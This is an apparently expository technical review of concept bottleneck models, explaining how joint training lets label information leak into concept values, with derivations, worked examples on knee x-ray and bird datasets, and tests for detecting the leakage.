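# Shortcut learning in jointly trained concept-based classifiers: how the concept-to-label mapping drifts from the true concepts and how to restrict it

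## What a concept-based classifier is and what a faithful mapping requires

A concept-based classifier is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of properties that people have named and annotated, such as "bone spur" on an x-ray or "striped wing" on a photograph of a bird. A second, much smaller model then computes the label from those estimates. The appeal is that a person can read the estimates and often the second model too. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to label through layers of unnamed units, so a doctor who doubts its answer has little to check it against.

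Researchers used the idea to recognise faces and animals as early as 2009, but networks trained directly from input to label soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that turns almost any neural network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM). The method resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept's annotation.

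In a medical example, grading knee osteoarthritis, the input x is a knee x-ray and the label y is a severity grade. The model predicts the grade from ten concepts that radiologists assess when they grade a knee. Five concern the inner side of the joint (bone spurs on the femur and on the tibia, hardened bone on each, and a narrowed joint space), and the other five are the same signs on the outer side. The concept encoder g maps the x-ray to ten numbers, ĉ = g(x), and the label head f maps those numbers to a grade, so the prediction is f(g(x)). By design, the predicted grade depends on the x-ray only through the ten numbers. The model needs annotated concepts only during training.

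### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example i has an input x_i, annotated concept values c_i and a label y_i. The loss L_C penalises wrong concept values, and L_Y penalises wrong labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining the two losses.

Independent training solves two separate problems. The encoder learns from the concept annotations, and the head learns from the true concept values:

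$$\hat g=\arg\min_g \sum_i\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),y_i\big)$$

At test time the head receives the encoder's estimates, which it never met in training. Sequential training removes that mismatch. It keeps the same encoder, freezes it, and fits the head to the encoder's outputs, so that the head can adjust to the encoder's usual errors:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

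Joint training fits both parts at once on a weighted sum:

$$\hat f,\hat g=\arg\min_{f,g}\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big]$$

Only the last of the three losses lets errors in predicting the label change the encoder. The concept weight λ sets how much the annotations count relative to the label. As λ approaches 0, the concept term vanishes and the model becomes an ordinary black box with a ten-unit layer. As λ approaches infinity, the annotations alone determine the encoder and the head is fitted to its output, as in the sequential model.

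A good value of λ for one problem is a poor guide to the right value for another, because the losses have different scales and the number of concepts varies. Koh and colleagues chose the value with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee dataset and 0.01 for a bird dataset with 112 concepts. On the knee dataset, 0.01 was so low that correcting the concepts was useless.

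### Concept values, interventions and the concept oracle

The encoder can pass on its estimate of "bone spur" in three forms. A hard value is binary, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A soft value is a probability, say 0.83. A logit value is the unbounded score, here about 1.6, that the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into that probability. Some authors also use "hard" and "soft" to indicate the training order. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for an independently trained model with binary values and "soft CBM" for a jointly trained one with probabilities. But the form of the value and the training order are separate choices, and *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) makes explicit that soft values are compatible with all three training orders.

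An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one and recomputes the label. If the encoder has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, the radiologist sets that value to "absent" and gets a new grade. In simulated tests on the knees, Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two concepts lowered the root mean square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Logits have no true value to copy in, because the annotation is only "present" or "absent". Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to the 95th or 5th percentile of its training values, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice.

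An intervention changes a number inside the model and does not imply that the concept causes the patient's disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong "swelling" value can still improve the predicted grade.

The concept oracle is a label head trained and tested on the true concept values, and it serves as the reference for what the concepts alone can predict. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) measured an error of 0.16 for the oracle with all ten knee concepts, against 0.42 for the jointly trained model, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* Their independently trained model uses the same head as the oracle but has an error of 0.44, so that entire gap comes from the encoder's errors in predicting the concepts. The ten concepts are thus close to a complete concept set, which is one that suffices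 to predict the label. Formally, completeness requires I(y; x | c) ≈ 0, meaning that the image adds almost nothing about the label once the true concepts are known.

### The knee and bird datasets

The knee x-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have the disease or are at high risk of it. There are 36,369 x-rays from 4,172 patients, each showing one knee at one visit. Radiologists annotated the concepts image by image, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept values. Except for joint space narrowing, they assessed the concepts only in participants who reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues, following earlier work, set the missing values to zero. The two lowest grades could then no longer be distinguished by their concept values, so they merged those grades. They also dropped eight of the original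 eighteen concepts, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. For most of the remaining ten, the value treated as true is a single radiologist's reading.

The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, marked 312 attributes on each photograph and often disagreed, for instance on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues resolved these disagreements by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then removed attributes present in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

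Concept values on CUB are therefore a fixed function of the species. An encoder that recognised the species by any means could get all 112 concepts right, including the wing colour of a bird whose wings are out of view. So high concept accuracy on CUB is weaker evidence that the encoder detects the concepts themselves than the same accuracy on OAI would be.

### Why joint training caught on

The 2020 comparison by Koh and colleagues made joint training look like the natural choice. The table gives the errors they reported. The standard network's concept errors come from a linear model that they fitted afterwards to its internal activations.

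| Training | CUB label error | CUB concept error | OAI label error (RMSE) | OAI concept error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.680 |

On the bird task, independent and sequential training each raised label error by between six and seven percentage points over the standard network. Joint training removed nearly two thirds of that increase, and its concept error was, if anything, slightly lower. On the knee task, all three CBMs did at least as well as the standard network. The case for joint training therefore rested on the bird results, and partly on giving the head logits. When Koh and colleagues gave the head of the joint bird model probabilities instead, its label error rose to 0.224, though interventions worked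 better.

They took low concept error as a sign that the learned concepts matched the annotated ones, and therefore expected interventions to work. With binary concepts, low error does not fully support this inference. Concept error measures only whether a value falls on the right side of a threshold, so a probability of 0.6 counts the same as one of 0.95. It does not measure what else makes the value change.

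### What a faithful mapping requires

In a faithful mapping the label head uses each concept value as the annotated concept and as nothing else. With a linear head the score of a label is

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\,\hat c_j$$

and the temptation is to read the weight w_yj as the contribution of concept j to label y. That reading is sound only if ĉ_j stands for concept j.

Suppose an encoder outputs 0.7 for "bone spur" on mildly affected knees that have a spur, and 0.95 on severely affected knees that have one. Every value lies on the right side of 0.5, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the head can still infer severity from the difference between 0.7 and 0.95, and training will give the spur a larger weight than its presence alone justifies. A radiologist who reads the weights will overestimate the importance of spurs. If she confirms the spur on a mild knee by setting its value to 1,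 the predicted grade jumps, although she has added no new information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) warns of the same misreading: a predicted probability of "increased tremors" may point strongly to Parkinson's disease in a model even when the data contain no such correlation between tremors and the disease.

The head can be wrong even when the concept values are clean. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) define the "intended semantics" of a concept-based model as a condition on both the concepts and the head. Each learned concept must correspond to one true concept, up to reordering and reversible relabelling. The head must undo the relabelling and then apply the true rule, including on combinations of concepts that never occurred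 in training.

In their test problem, a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. If the training set lacks pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second, the model can reach perfect training accuracy by reducing each digit to its parity and subtracting the second parity from the first. It then fails on exactly the missing pairs. They call such a solution a joint reasoning shortcut. Their analysis covers models that learn without concept annotations, where the danger is greatest. Annotations fix which unit stands for which concept, but they do not guarantee that the head learns the right rule for combinations missing from the data.

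Faithfulness also limits accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. A head that uses only the annotated concepts cannot be expected to do better than the concept oracle, even if the image contains more information about the label. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that concept sets are normally incomplete in practice, and bases his defence of some impurity on that premise.

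### Leakage, and in what sense it is a shortcut

Leakage is information in the learned concept values, about the label or about other concepts, beyond what the true concept values contain. For the label, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write it as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which the learned values reduce the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. Parisini and colleagues add leakage between concepts. Bone spurs and a narrowed joint space tend to occur together, so a correct "bone spur" value carries some information about narrowing anyway, and only the excess over that natural association counts.

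*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* instead defines leakage by comparing soft concept values with their hard versions, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor on true concepts. A surplus proves that the concept values carry extra information, unless the model has a declared side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the concepts. A model can also leak without showing a surplus, because the encoder's ordinary mistakes can hide the gain. The joint knee model, for example, performs far worse than its oracle, but its concept values could still leak.

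Shortcut learning is the older and broader notion. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on systematically different data, where the intended rule would still work. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so the network learns location and ignores shape. Ordinary test images follow the same pattern, so the error shows up only when the stars are moved.

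Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that shortcuts affect deep networks in general, and that merging the two notions obscures where a given shortcut comes from. Both have a point, because leakage is a shortcut relative to the rule that people intended for the head, but the model as a whole may not be using one. Suppose that, in the example with the dropped "cysts" concept, a jointly trained encoder mixes evidence of cysts into its "bone spur" value. Cysts are a real sign of the disease, so the predicted grade may stay accurate at any hospital. In that case, the mapping from x-ray to grade is not a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. The mapping from concept to grade is still a shortcut, since it works on that encoder's values but fails when a radiologist enters the true value and the head receives inputs from a different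 distribution than the one it learned on.

An encoder may also detect "bone spur" from a marker that one hospital prints on its x-rays. This is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, whether or not the concept's value leaks anything about the grade. Annotated concepts do not rule this out. Standard CBMs "are not immune to shortcut learning" (*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, 2025) and may hide a shortcut among their other concepts. Detecting it requires changing the images, as Koh and colleagues did when they swapped the backgrounds in the bird images.

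## How joint training pulls the concept layer away from the annotations

Joint training updates the encoder's weights with two losses at once, and only one of them uses the concept annotations. Koh and colleagues considered this an advantage because the model can refine its version of each concept to make the label easier to predict. That refinement also adds label information to the concept values.

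### What the label loss does to a concept value

Consider a classifier with logit concept values z_j, a linear head with weight w_kj from concept j to label k, and the usual cross-entropy losses. Let p_k be the probability that the model currently gives to label k. For one training example with correct label y, the derivative of the joint loss with respect to z_j is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\underbrace{\sum_k p_k w_{kj}-w_{yj}}_{\text{label term}}+\underbrace{\lambda\big(\sigma(z_j)-c_j\big)}_{\text{concept term}}$$

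Gradient descent updates the encoder's weights so that z_j moves against this derivative. The annotation c_j appears only in the concept term. The label term depends on the head's weights and the current prediction. The label term pushes z_j up when the correct label has a larger weight on concept j than the labels to which the model currently gives high probability, and down when that weight is smaller.

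Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have striped wings, and the head starts with a slightly larger "striped wing" weight for A. The label term raises the "striped wing" value when the model mistakes a photograph of A for B and lowers it when the model mistakes a photograph of B for A, even though the annotation is 1 for both species. After many such steps, the value separates A from B. A larger difference between the two head weights then lowers the label loss further, so training increases the small initial difference.

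Soft values can leak under independent and sequential training too, but nothing there steers the leaked information towards the label.

The two terms also differ in size. The concept term lies between −λ and λ, so it is at most 0.01 in magnitude with λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues chose for the bird dataset. While the model is unsure of the label, the label term is on the scale of the differences between head weights. It shrinks to zero as p_y approaches 1, so the pull is strongest on examples whose concepts do not determine the label.

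The concept loss also allows a concept's value to encode other information about the image. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes this using mutual information. Minimising the concept loss maximises I(ĉ_j; c_j), the information the value carries about its concept. No part of the joint loss limits I(ĉ_j; x | c_j), the information the value carries about the rest of the image. In the worst case, a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss.

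### The room that the concept loss leaves free

When a binary concept is present, its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the concept's logit. The loss is 0.0067 at a logit of 5 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8, and the corresponding probabilities, 0.993 and 0.9997, both look like certain detections. With the concept loss weighted by λ = 0.01, the joint loss differs by only about 0.00006 between the two logits. But the head's input differs by 3. If the head's weights on this concept differ by 1 between two labels, that difference multiplies the odds between the labels by e³, or about 20. An encoder can therefore give the concept a logit of 8 for species A and 5 for species B with almost no effect on the concept loss and no change in concept accuracy.

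Soft values leave less room for passing extra information to the head. After the sigmoid, logits of 8 and 5 are only 0.0064 apart, and the head would need a weight difference of about 470 to get the same effect. To pass on more information, the encoder has to use the middle of the range. Moving a present concept from 0.95 down to 0.6 adds 0.46 nats to the concept loss, about 70 times as much as moving a logit from 8 to 5. This discourages the encoder from making such a move at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.01 the weighted penalty is only 0.005, while the label loss for 200 species starts near ln 200 ≈ 5.3.

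Parisini and colleagues report two models that fit this account. Both learned three binary concepts from a small synthetic tabular dataset, with λ = 5. One used soft values and the other used logits, and they were almost equally accurate on the concepts (0.993 and 0.995) and on the label (0.990 and 0.991). When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the soft model's head did as well as a head trained on the true values, while the logit model's head fell 30 percentage points short. Parisini and colleagues chose the pair because their scores matched, so it does not show how often this happens, and some of the gap may arise because binary true values are awkward to enter as logits.

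The knee models of Koh and colleagues have no such flat region, because they treat the concepts as graded quantities and use squared error. Any departure from the annotation increases the concept loss, but a small one increases it very little (a departure of 0.1 adds 0.01), and a head with large weights can magnify its effect on the prediction.

### An illustration: one concept annotated twice

The following calculation uses invented quantities to show how that magnification works. Let the label be a number, y = c + u. Here c is an annotated concept, and u is some other property of the image, with mean 0, variance 1, no annotation and no correlation with c. Suppose the annotators recorded c twice under two names. The encoder can detect both c and u, and it outputs

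$$\hat c_1=c+a_1u,\qquad \hat c_2=c+a_2u$$

where a₁ and a₂ measure how much of u leaks into each value. The head computes w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1, so that c itself always enters the prediction with the correct weight. The prediction is then c + (w·a)u, where w·a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂. Its expected squared error is (1 − w·a)², and the squared errors of the two concept values add up to |a|² = a₁² + a₂². For given head weights, joint training therefore minimises

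$$(1-w\cdot a)^2+\lambda|a|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives λa = (1 − w·a)w, so the best a is a multiple of w. With W² = w₁² + w₂², the share of u that reaches the label and the resulting concept error are

$$w\cdot a=\frac{W^2}{W^2+\lambda},\qquad |a|^2=\frac{W^2}{(W^2+\lambda)^2}$$

and the joint loss at this minimum is λ/(W² + λ). For λ = 1:

| W² | Head weights | Share of u in the prediction | Concept error | Joint loss |
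|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 2.56 and −1.56 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 7.52 and −6.52 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Large weights of opposite sign leak more of u into the label prediction, while the leak is harder to see in the concept values. With the largest weights in the table, the encoder adds 0.075u to one value and subtracts 0.065u from the other. The head's output equals the average of the two values plus about seven times their difference. Because c cancels, the difference is 0.14u, and multiplying it by seven recovers nearly all of u. A person who reads the weights would conclude that one name for c is strong evidence for a high label and the other is strong evidence against it, although both names refer to the same property.

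The joint loss falls steadily as the weights grow, so training pushes the weights up. Once W² exceeds λ, the concept error also falls as the weights grow, so more leakage looks like better concept learning.

Raising λ alone does not guarantee a smaller share of u, because that share depends only on the ratio W²/λ. If λ becomes ten times larger, weights about 3.2 times larger restore the same share, with a tenth of the concept error. This holds only if the head's weights are not penalized.

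The effect depends on the duplicate annotation. With a single copy of c, the head's weight must be 1 and the share of u is 1/(1 + λ), which is 9% at λ = 10. Real datasets rarely contain exact duplicates, but near-duplicates are fairly common. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of "black", which entails "dark colour". The bird attributes also come in groups, such as the possible wing colours, in which some values largely determine the others. Any weighted sum of concepts that stays constant across the annotations has the same effect as the difference between the two copies, because the head can put a large weight on that sum without changing its output on true concept values.

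The calculation is exaggerated in one respect because it assumes that the encoder measures c and u without error. If the two values had independent noise, their noise variance would be multiplied by W² in the prediction, which limits how large the weights can usefully become. Real training also starts from small weights and stops after a finite number of steps.

Intervening on the concept values reveals this arrangement. With the largest weights, replacing the first value with the true c typically changes that value by 0.075, but it raises the squared label error from 0.0001 to 0.33. Replacing the second value as well raises the error to 1, the same as for a model that ignores u.

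### One knee concept at a time

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage on the knee x-rays by reducing the concept layer to one unit. They trained a separate model for each of the ten concepts, kept λ = 1 as Koh and colleagues had, and compared each model with a concept oracle that received only the true value of the same concept. If the layer acts as a bottleneck, each model should do about as well as its oracle. The table gives root mean square errors for the grade, with the means calculated from the ten published values.

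| Model | Range over the ten concepts | Mean | All ten concepts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

Every one-concept joint model had a much lower error than its oracle, and the choice of concept made little difference. The tenth concept is one of the two least informative, judged by its oracle error of 0.80, but the joint model built on it had the lowest error of all ten, 0.44. The standard network of Koh and colleagues, which has no concept loss, also had an error of 0.44. The single annotated unit had become a general severity score, although it was still labeled as the original concept.

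A single value can carry this much information because it is a real number, while the annotation takes only a few levels. The knee head that Koh and colleagues designed is a small three-layer network, and the output of such a network can change sharply with small differences in one value. The head therefore does not need a second copy of the concept to subtract.

The one-concept test is harsher than ordinary use because the joint loss contains one concept term instead of ten, which gives the label more relative weight at the same λ. Margeloiu and colleagues report that the joint model is sensitive to λ. With all ten concepts, the joint model no longer outperforms the oracle. The one-concept result shows that joint training will use a concept value to carry information about the grade when the concepts are not enough to predict it, but it does not measure how much the ten-concept model leaks.

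Margeloiu and colleagues compared heads on the bird data with a full set of concepts. They measured each concept's importance in each prediction using Integrated Gradients, which divides a model's output among its inputs by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. They then compared these importances with the oracle's using the coefficient of determination R² (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). R² with the oracle was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model. Between the sequential and joint models, it was only 0.07.

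Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the joint model uses its concepts as proxies for label information. But the sequential model scores only 0.47 even though its encoder never received a gradient from the label, so something other than joint training must account for a good part of the disagreement. Redundancy among the 112 attributes is a likely cause, since it allows heads with quite different weights to classify the same birds equally well. The drop from 0.47 to the joint model's 0.24 is therefore better evidence of what joint training adds than the 0.24 alone.

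### A missing concept

In the knee test, the grade was hard to predict from one concept because the other nine were missing. Mahinpei and colleagues built a smaller case where we can calculate exactly how much accuracy a model should lose when a concept is missing. They drew three independent numbers from a normal distribution and defined three binary concepts, each present when its number is positive. The label is 1 if at least two of the three concepts are present. The encoder receives seven features that are non-linear functions of the three numbers. One of the models had only two concept units, with annotations for only the first two concepts.

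The jointly trained two-concept model reached an AUC of 0.999 on the label, while a network that received the true values of the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

Those last two figures are exactly what the two concepts allow. In a quarter of cases both are present and the label is certainly 1. In another quarter both are absent and the label is certainly 0. In the remaining half they disagree, the third concept decides, and any guess is right half the time. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore

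$$\tfrac14+\tfrac14+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$$

The AUC follows from the same cases. A positive and a negative example get equal scores only when both come from the half where the concepts disagree, which happens for a quarter of such pairs. A tie counts as half a success, so the AUC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, arguing that two of three concepts give two thirds of the information and that a guess supplies the third concept half of the time. This does not follow, because they count correctly known concepts instead of correctly predicted labels, and the mistake understates their own result. Their two-concept models exceeded 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1, at least 15 percentage points above what the annotated concepts can support.

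To find where the extra information was, they checked how well each concept unit predicted each of the three concepts. At λ = 0.1, the two units predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, and the missing, unannotated concept with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. An AUC of 0.75 is about the highest a unit can reach for the missing concept while still predicting its own almost perfectly. Suppose a unit ranks all examples perfectly by its own concept and then, within each of the two groups, perfectly by the missing one. Of the pairs of examples that differ in the missing concept, half also differ in the unit's own concept, and the unit ranks those correctly for the missing concept only half the time. It always ranks the other pairs correctly, so its AUC for the missing concept is ½·½ + ½·1 = 0.75.

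Even with all three concepts annotated, each unit predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67. A similar calculation suggests that a trace of the label in every unit, which the label term in the gradient produces, is enough to explain most of this effect. A unit that ranks examples first by its own concept and then by the label would predict each of the other concepts with an AUC of 0.625, because the label is correlated with all of them. The head's weights also drifted, making the first concept look more important than it is, even though the rule treats all three identically.

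Larger experiments also link missing concepts to leakage. Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts from three synthetic datasets, which lowered the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts from 100% to between 66% and 79%. They then compared soft models with the full and reduced sets at three levels of λ, and found more leakage with the reduced set in eight of nine comparisons. Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from the bird data and found that label accuracy fell further in independently trained models than in models that leak more. With 22 concepts left, an independently trained model identified only 47.6% of the photographs correctly. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that leakage is more likely when the concepts do not fully describe the label.

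In an extreme case, Almudévar and colleagues trained models to name the shape of an object in computer-generated scenes. The annotated concepts were the object's colour and size, which are of little use for predicting its shape. Two variants that pass hard concept values to the head classified about 30% of the shapes correctly. The jointly trained CBM classified 100% correctly, with 100% concept accuracy, so its units labelled as colours and sizes also carried the information the head needed to identify the shape.

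Almudévar and colleagues also measured what other information those units contained. Beyond what the true concepts reveal, the concept layer removed 18% of the uncertainty about the colours of the floor and wall, compared with 46% for a network without concept training. It removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, compared with 43% without concept training. Orientation has no bearing on the label, so the label loss does not reward keeping it. The gradient argument therefore explains only part of what ends up in the concept values, and the rest stays because nothing in training removes it.

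### Drift when no concept is missing

A complete concept set removes the need for leakage, but the label term still contributes to the gradient. Parisini and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which two binary concepts fully determine the label, which is 1 whenever at least one of them is present. They trained three models and plotted histograms of the first concept's predicted value, coloured by the true values of both concepts and the label.

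In the hard model, whose encoder learned from the annotations alone, nearly all values lay close to 0 or 1, with a small peak near 0.5 for uncertain cases. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the values also varied with the other concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, the histogram of these values resembled the label's distribution more than the concept's.

The gradient explains the change. When the first concept is absent and the second is present, the label is 1. Both concepts have positive weights in the head, so until the model is confident of the label, the label term pushes both concept values up, including the first, which should be 0. Raising that value from 0.02 to 0.4 adds 0.49 nats to the concept loss. After weighting by λ, the increase is substantial at λ = 1 but only 0.005 at λ = 0.01. The value stays below 0.5, so it still counts as correct. But as Makonnen and colleagues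 point out, a value that contains such additions can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. Here, 0.4 would mean that the concept is absent but the label is probably 1.

Joint training pulls the concept values further from the annotations when the head is too simple for the true rule. Suppose a narrowed joint space matters more when there is also a bone spur. A linear head cannot represent that interaction, but a deep encoder can compute it, and the label term pushes the encoder to include the result in the concept values. Parisini and colleagues tested this by adding products of concepts to the labelling rules of their three datasets. On one dataset, made up of images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, a linear head trained on the true concepts reached 85.9% accuracy, while a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1 reached 99.8%. Across the three datasets, the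 mismatch between head and rule increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. The linear head's weights are easy to read, but part of the rule is now hidden in the encoder.

None of this may show up in concept or label accuracy. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, on the original version of the same image data, where the head can represent the rule. Both had concept and label accuracies of 1.000. When the true concept values replaced the predicted ones, the model with λ = 0.1 kept its label accuracy, but that of the model with λ = 0.01 fell by 67 percentage points, even though all its predicted values had been on the correct side of 0.5.

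## Measuring the drift

A model that leaks can still have perfect concept and label accuracy, so detecting the drift requires other tests. Most of these need held-out examples with concept annotations. Comparing the model with the concept oracle is a sensible first test because it needs one extra label head, while the leakage scores need careful estimates of mutual information.

### Comparing the label score with the concept oracle's

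A label score above what the best possible head achieves on the true concepts proves leakage, unless the model has a side channel. A linear oracle may fall far short of that best possible head. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts, from linear to more complex. If the linear oracle does badly but the flexible oracle and the classifier with its linear head both do well, the encoder may only have encoded combinations of the annotated concepts in the concept values. If the classifier also beats the flexible oracle, it is using information from outside the annotated concepts.

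The oracle and the classifier must also have the same kind of head, trained in the same way. In one experiment with dSprites, a set of computer-generated images of squares, ellipses and hearts, Parisini and colleagues report label accuracies of 80.7% for a linear oracle, 92.8% for a hard model and 98.3% for a soft model. The hard model's head learns from true binary values, as the oracle's does, so leakage can hardly explain its 12-point surplus over the oracle. The two heads probably differed in form or training, and the soft model's surplus of almost 18 points therefore probably doesn't come from leakage alone. An independently trained hard model is a useful second reference because it can reveal such a mismatch.

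Comparing a model's accuracy with the oracle's misses leakage whenever the encoder's ordinary mistakes lower accuracy more than the leaked information raises it, so a model that scores below the oracle may still leak. When Parisini and colleagues removed two of the five dSprites concepts, their soft model with λ = 10 scored 68.2%, below the oracle's 74.9%.

### Intervening on every concept

Replacing every predicted concept value with the true one removes the encoder's errors. The head then receives the same input as the oracle, so any remaining difference comes from the head.

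Koh and colleagues ran this test on the knee x-rays, replacing the ten predicted concept values with the true ones, one after another in a fixed order. The error in the predicted grade fell in their independent, sequential and joint models. They also trained a joint model with λ = 0.01 as a control, in which the true values slightly raised the error because its head had adapted to values that only its own encoder produced.

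A disappointing result can also come from a head that is too simple. Koh and colleagues found that interventions on the knees helped less when they replaced the three-layer head with a linear one. This was true even of the independently trained model, whose head had learned from true values all along, and they could not explain it. Parisini and colleagues allow for the head's limits by taking the oracle as the reference:

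$$S_{int}=A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{true}}$$

Here A_true is the accuracy of the model's own head on true concept values, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a head of the same form trained on those values. The result is called the intervention loss. It does not depend on the order in which concepts are replaced, because it is measured only after all of them have been replaced.

The intervention loss can be zero in a model that leaks. In the earlier illustration, the label is c + u, with a single annotation for c and none for u. At λ = 1 the encoder adds half of u to its value for c, the head's weight is 1, and the squared label error is 0.25. If we replace the value with the true c, the head predicts c, as the oracle does, so the intervention loss is zero, but the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1. Comparisons with both the oracle and the model's own score before the intervention are therefore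 worth recording.

Good intervention performance does not prove that a model is free of leakage, as Parisini and colleagues point out. They also treat poor performance as proof of leakage, but at least two other things can spoil an intervention. One is the difficulty of entering a true concept value as a logit. Koh and colleagues suspected that their use of percentiles for this partly explained why interventions worked less well on their joint and sequential bird models.

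The other is a concept that the encoder cannot detect. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark of small pictures of fictional robots, in which a known rule determines the robot's type from its body parts. The resolution is too low for a detector to tell whether a robot has knees. When they constrained the head so that its weight on knees became zero, correcting every concept raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 points for the unconstrained head. A head trained on the encoder's outputs may learn a weight near zero even without the constraint, since the predicted value is useless. It will then fall short of the oracle after an intervention, even if there is no leakage. A drop below the accuracy before the intervention is harder to explain without leakage.

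Skirzyński and colleagues added a control for drops in accuracy after concepts are corrected. They rounded each predicted concept value to 0 or 1, so that 0.7 became 1 and 0.2 became 0, which leaves the model's answers unchanged, including the wrong ones. With the concepts from the true rule, their CBM's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 92.0% when they corrected all the concepts. They also tested a CBM whose concept labels came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Replacing its predicted values with the dataset's concept labels lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding alone lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the head must have been relying on small differences between values that rounding removes.

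Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that such models rely on leakage. Some of the loss may have another cause, because rounding also removes the difference between an uncertain 0.55 and a confident 0.95, which a head can legitimately use. Still, the control is worth running early because it needs no concept annotations.

### Predicting one concept from another concept's value

Intervening on all the concepts gives one number for the whole model, but does not show which concept values have drifted or what information they contain. A direct way to find out is to train a small network to predict concept j from the learned value of concept i alone, and check whether it outperforms a network given the true value of concept i.

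Espinosa Zarlenga and other researchers turned this into the oracle impurity score (OIS) in 2023. Let π_ij be the AUC with which the value of concept i predicts the true concept j. With k concepts the score is

$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\big\rVert_F$$

where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Subtracting π(c, c) allows for the natural associations between concepts.

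In the three-concept model of Mahinpei and colleagues, the units predicted each other's concepts with AUCs of about 0.65, where independent concepts would give 0.5. If each unit predicted its own concept perfectly, the matrix of differences would have six entries of 0.15, and the OIS would be ⅔ × √(6 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.24.

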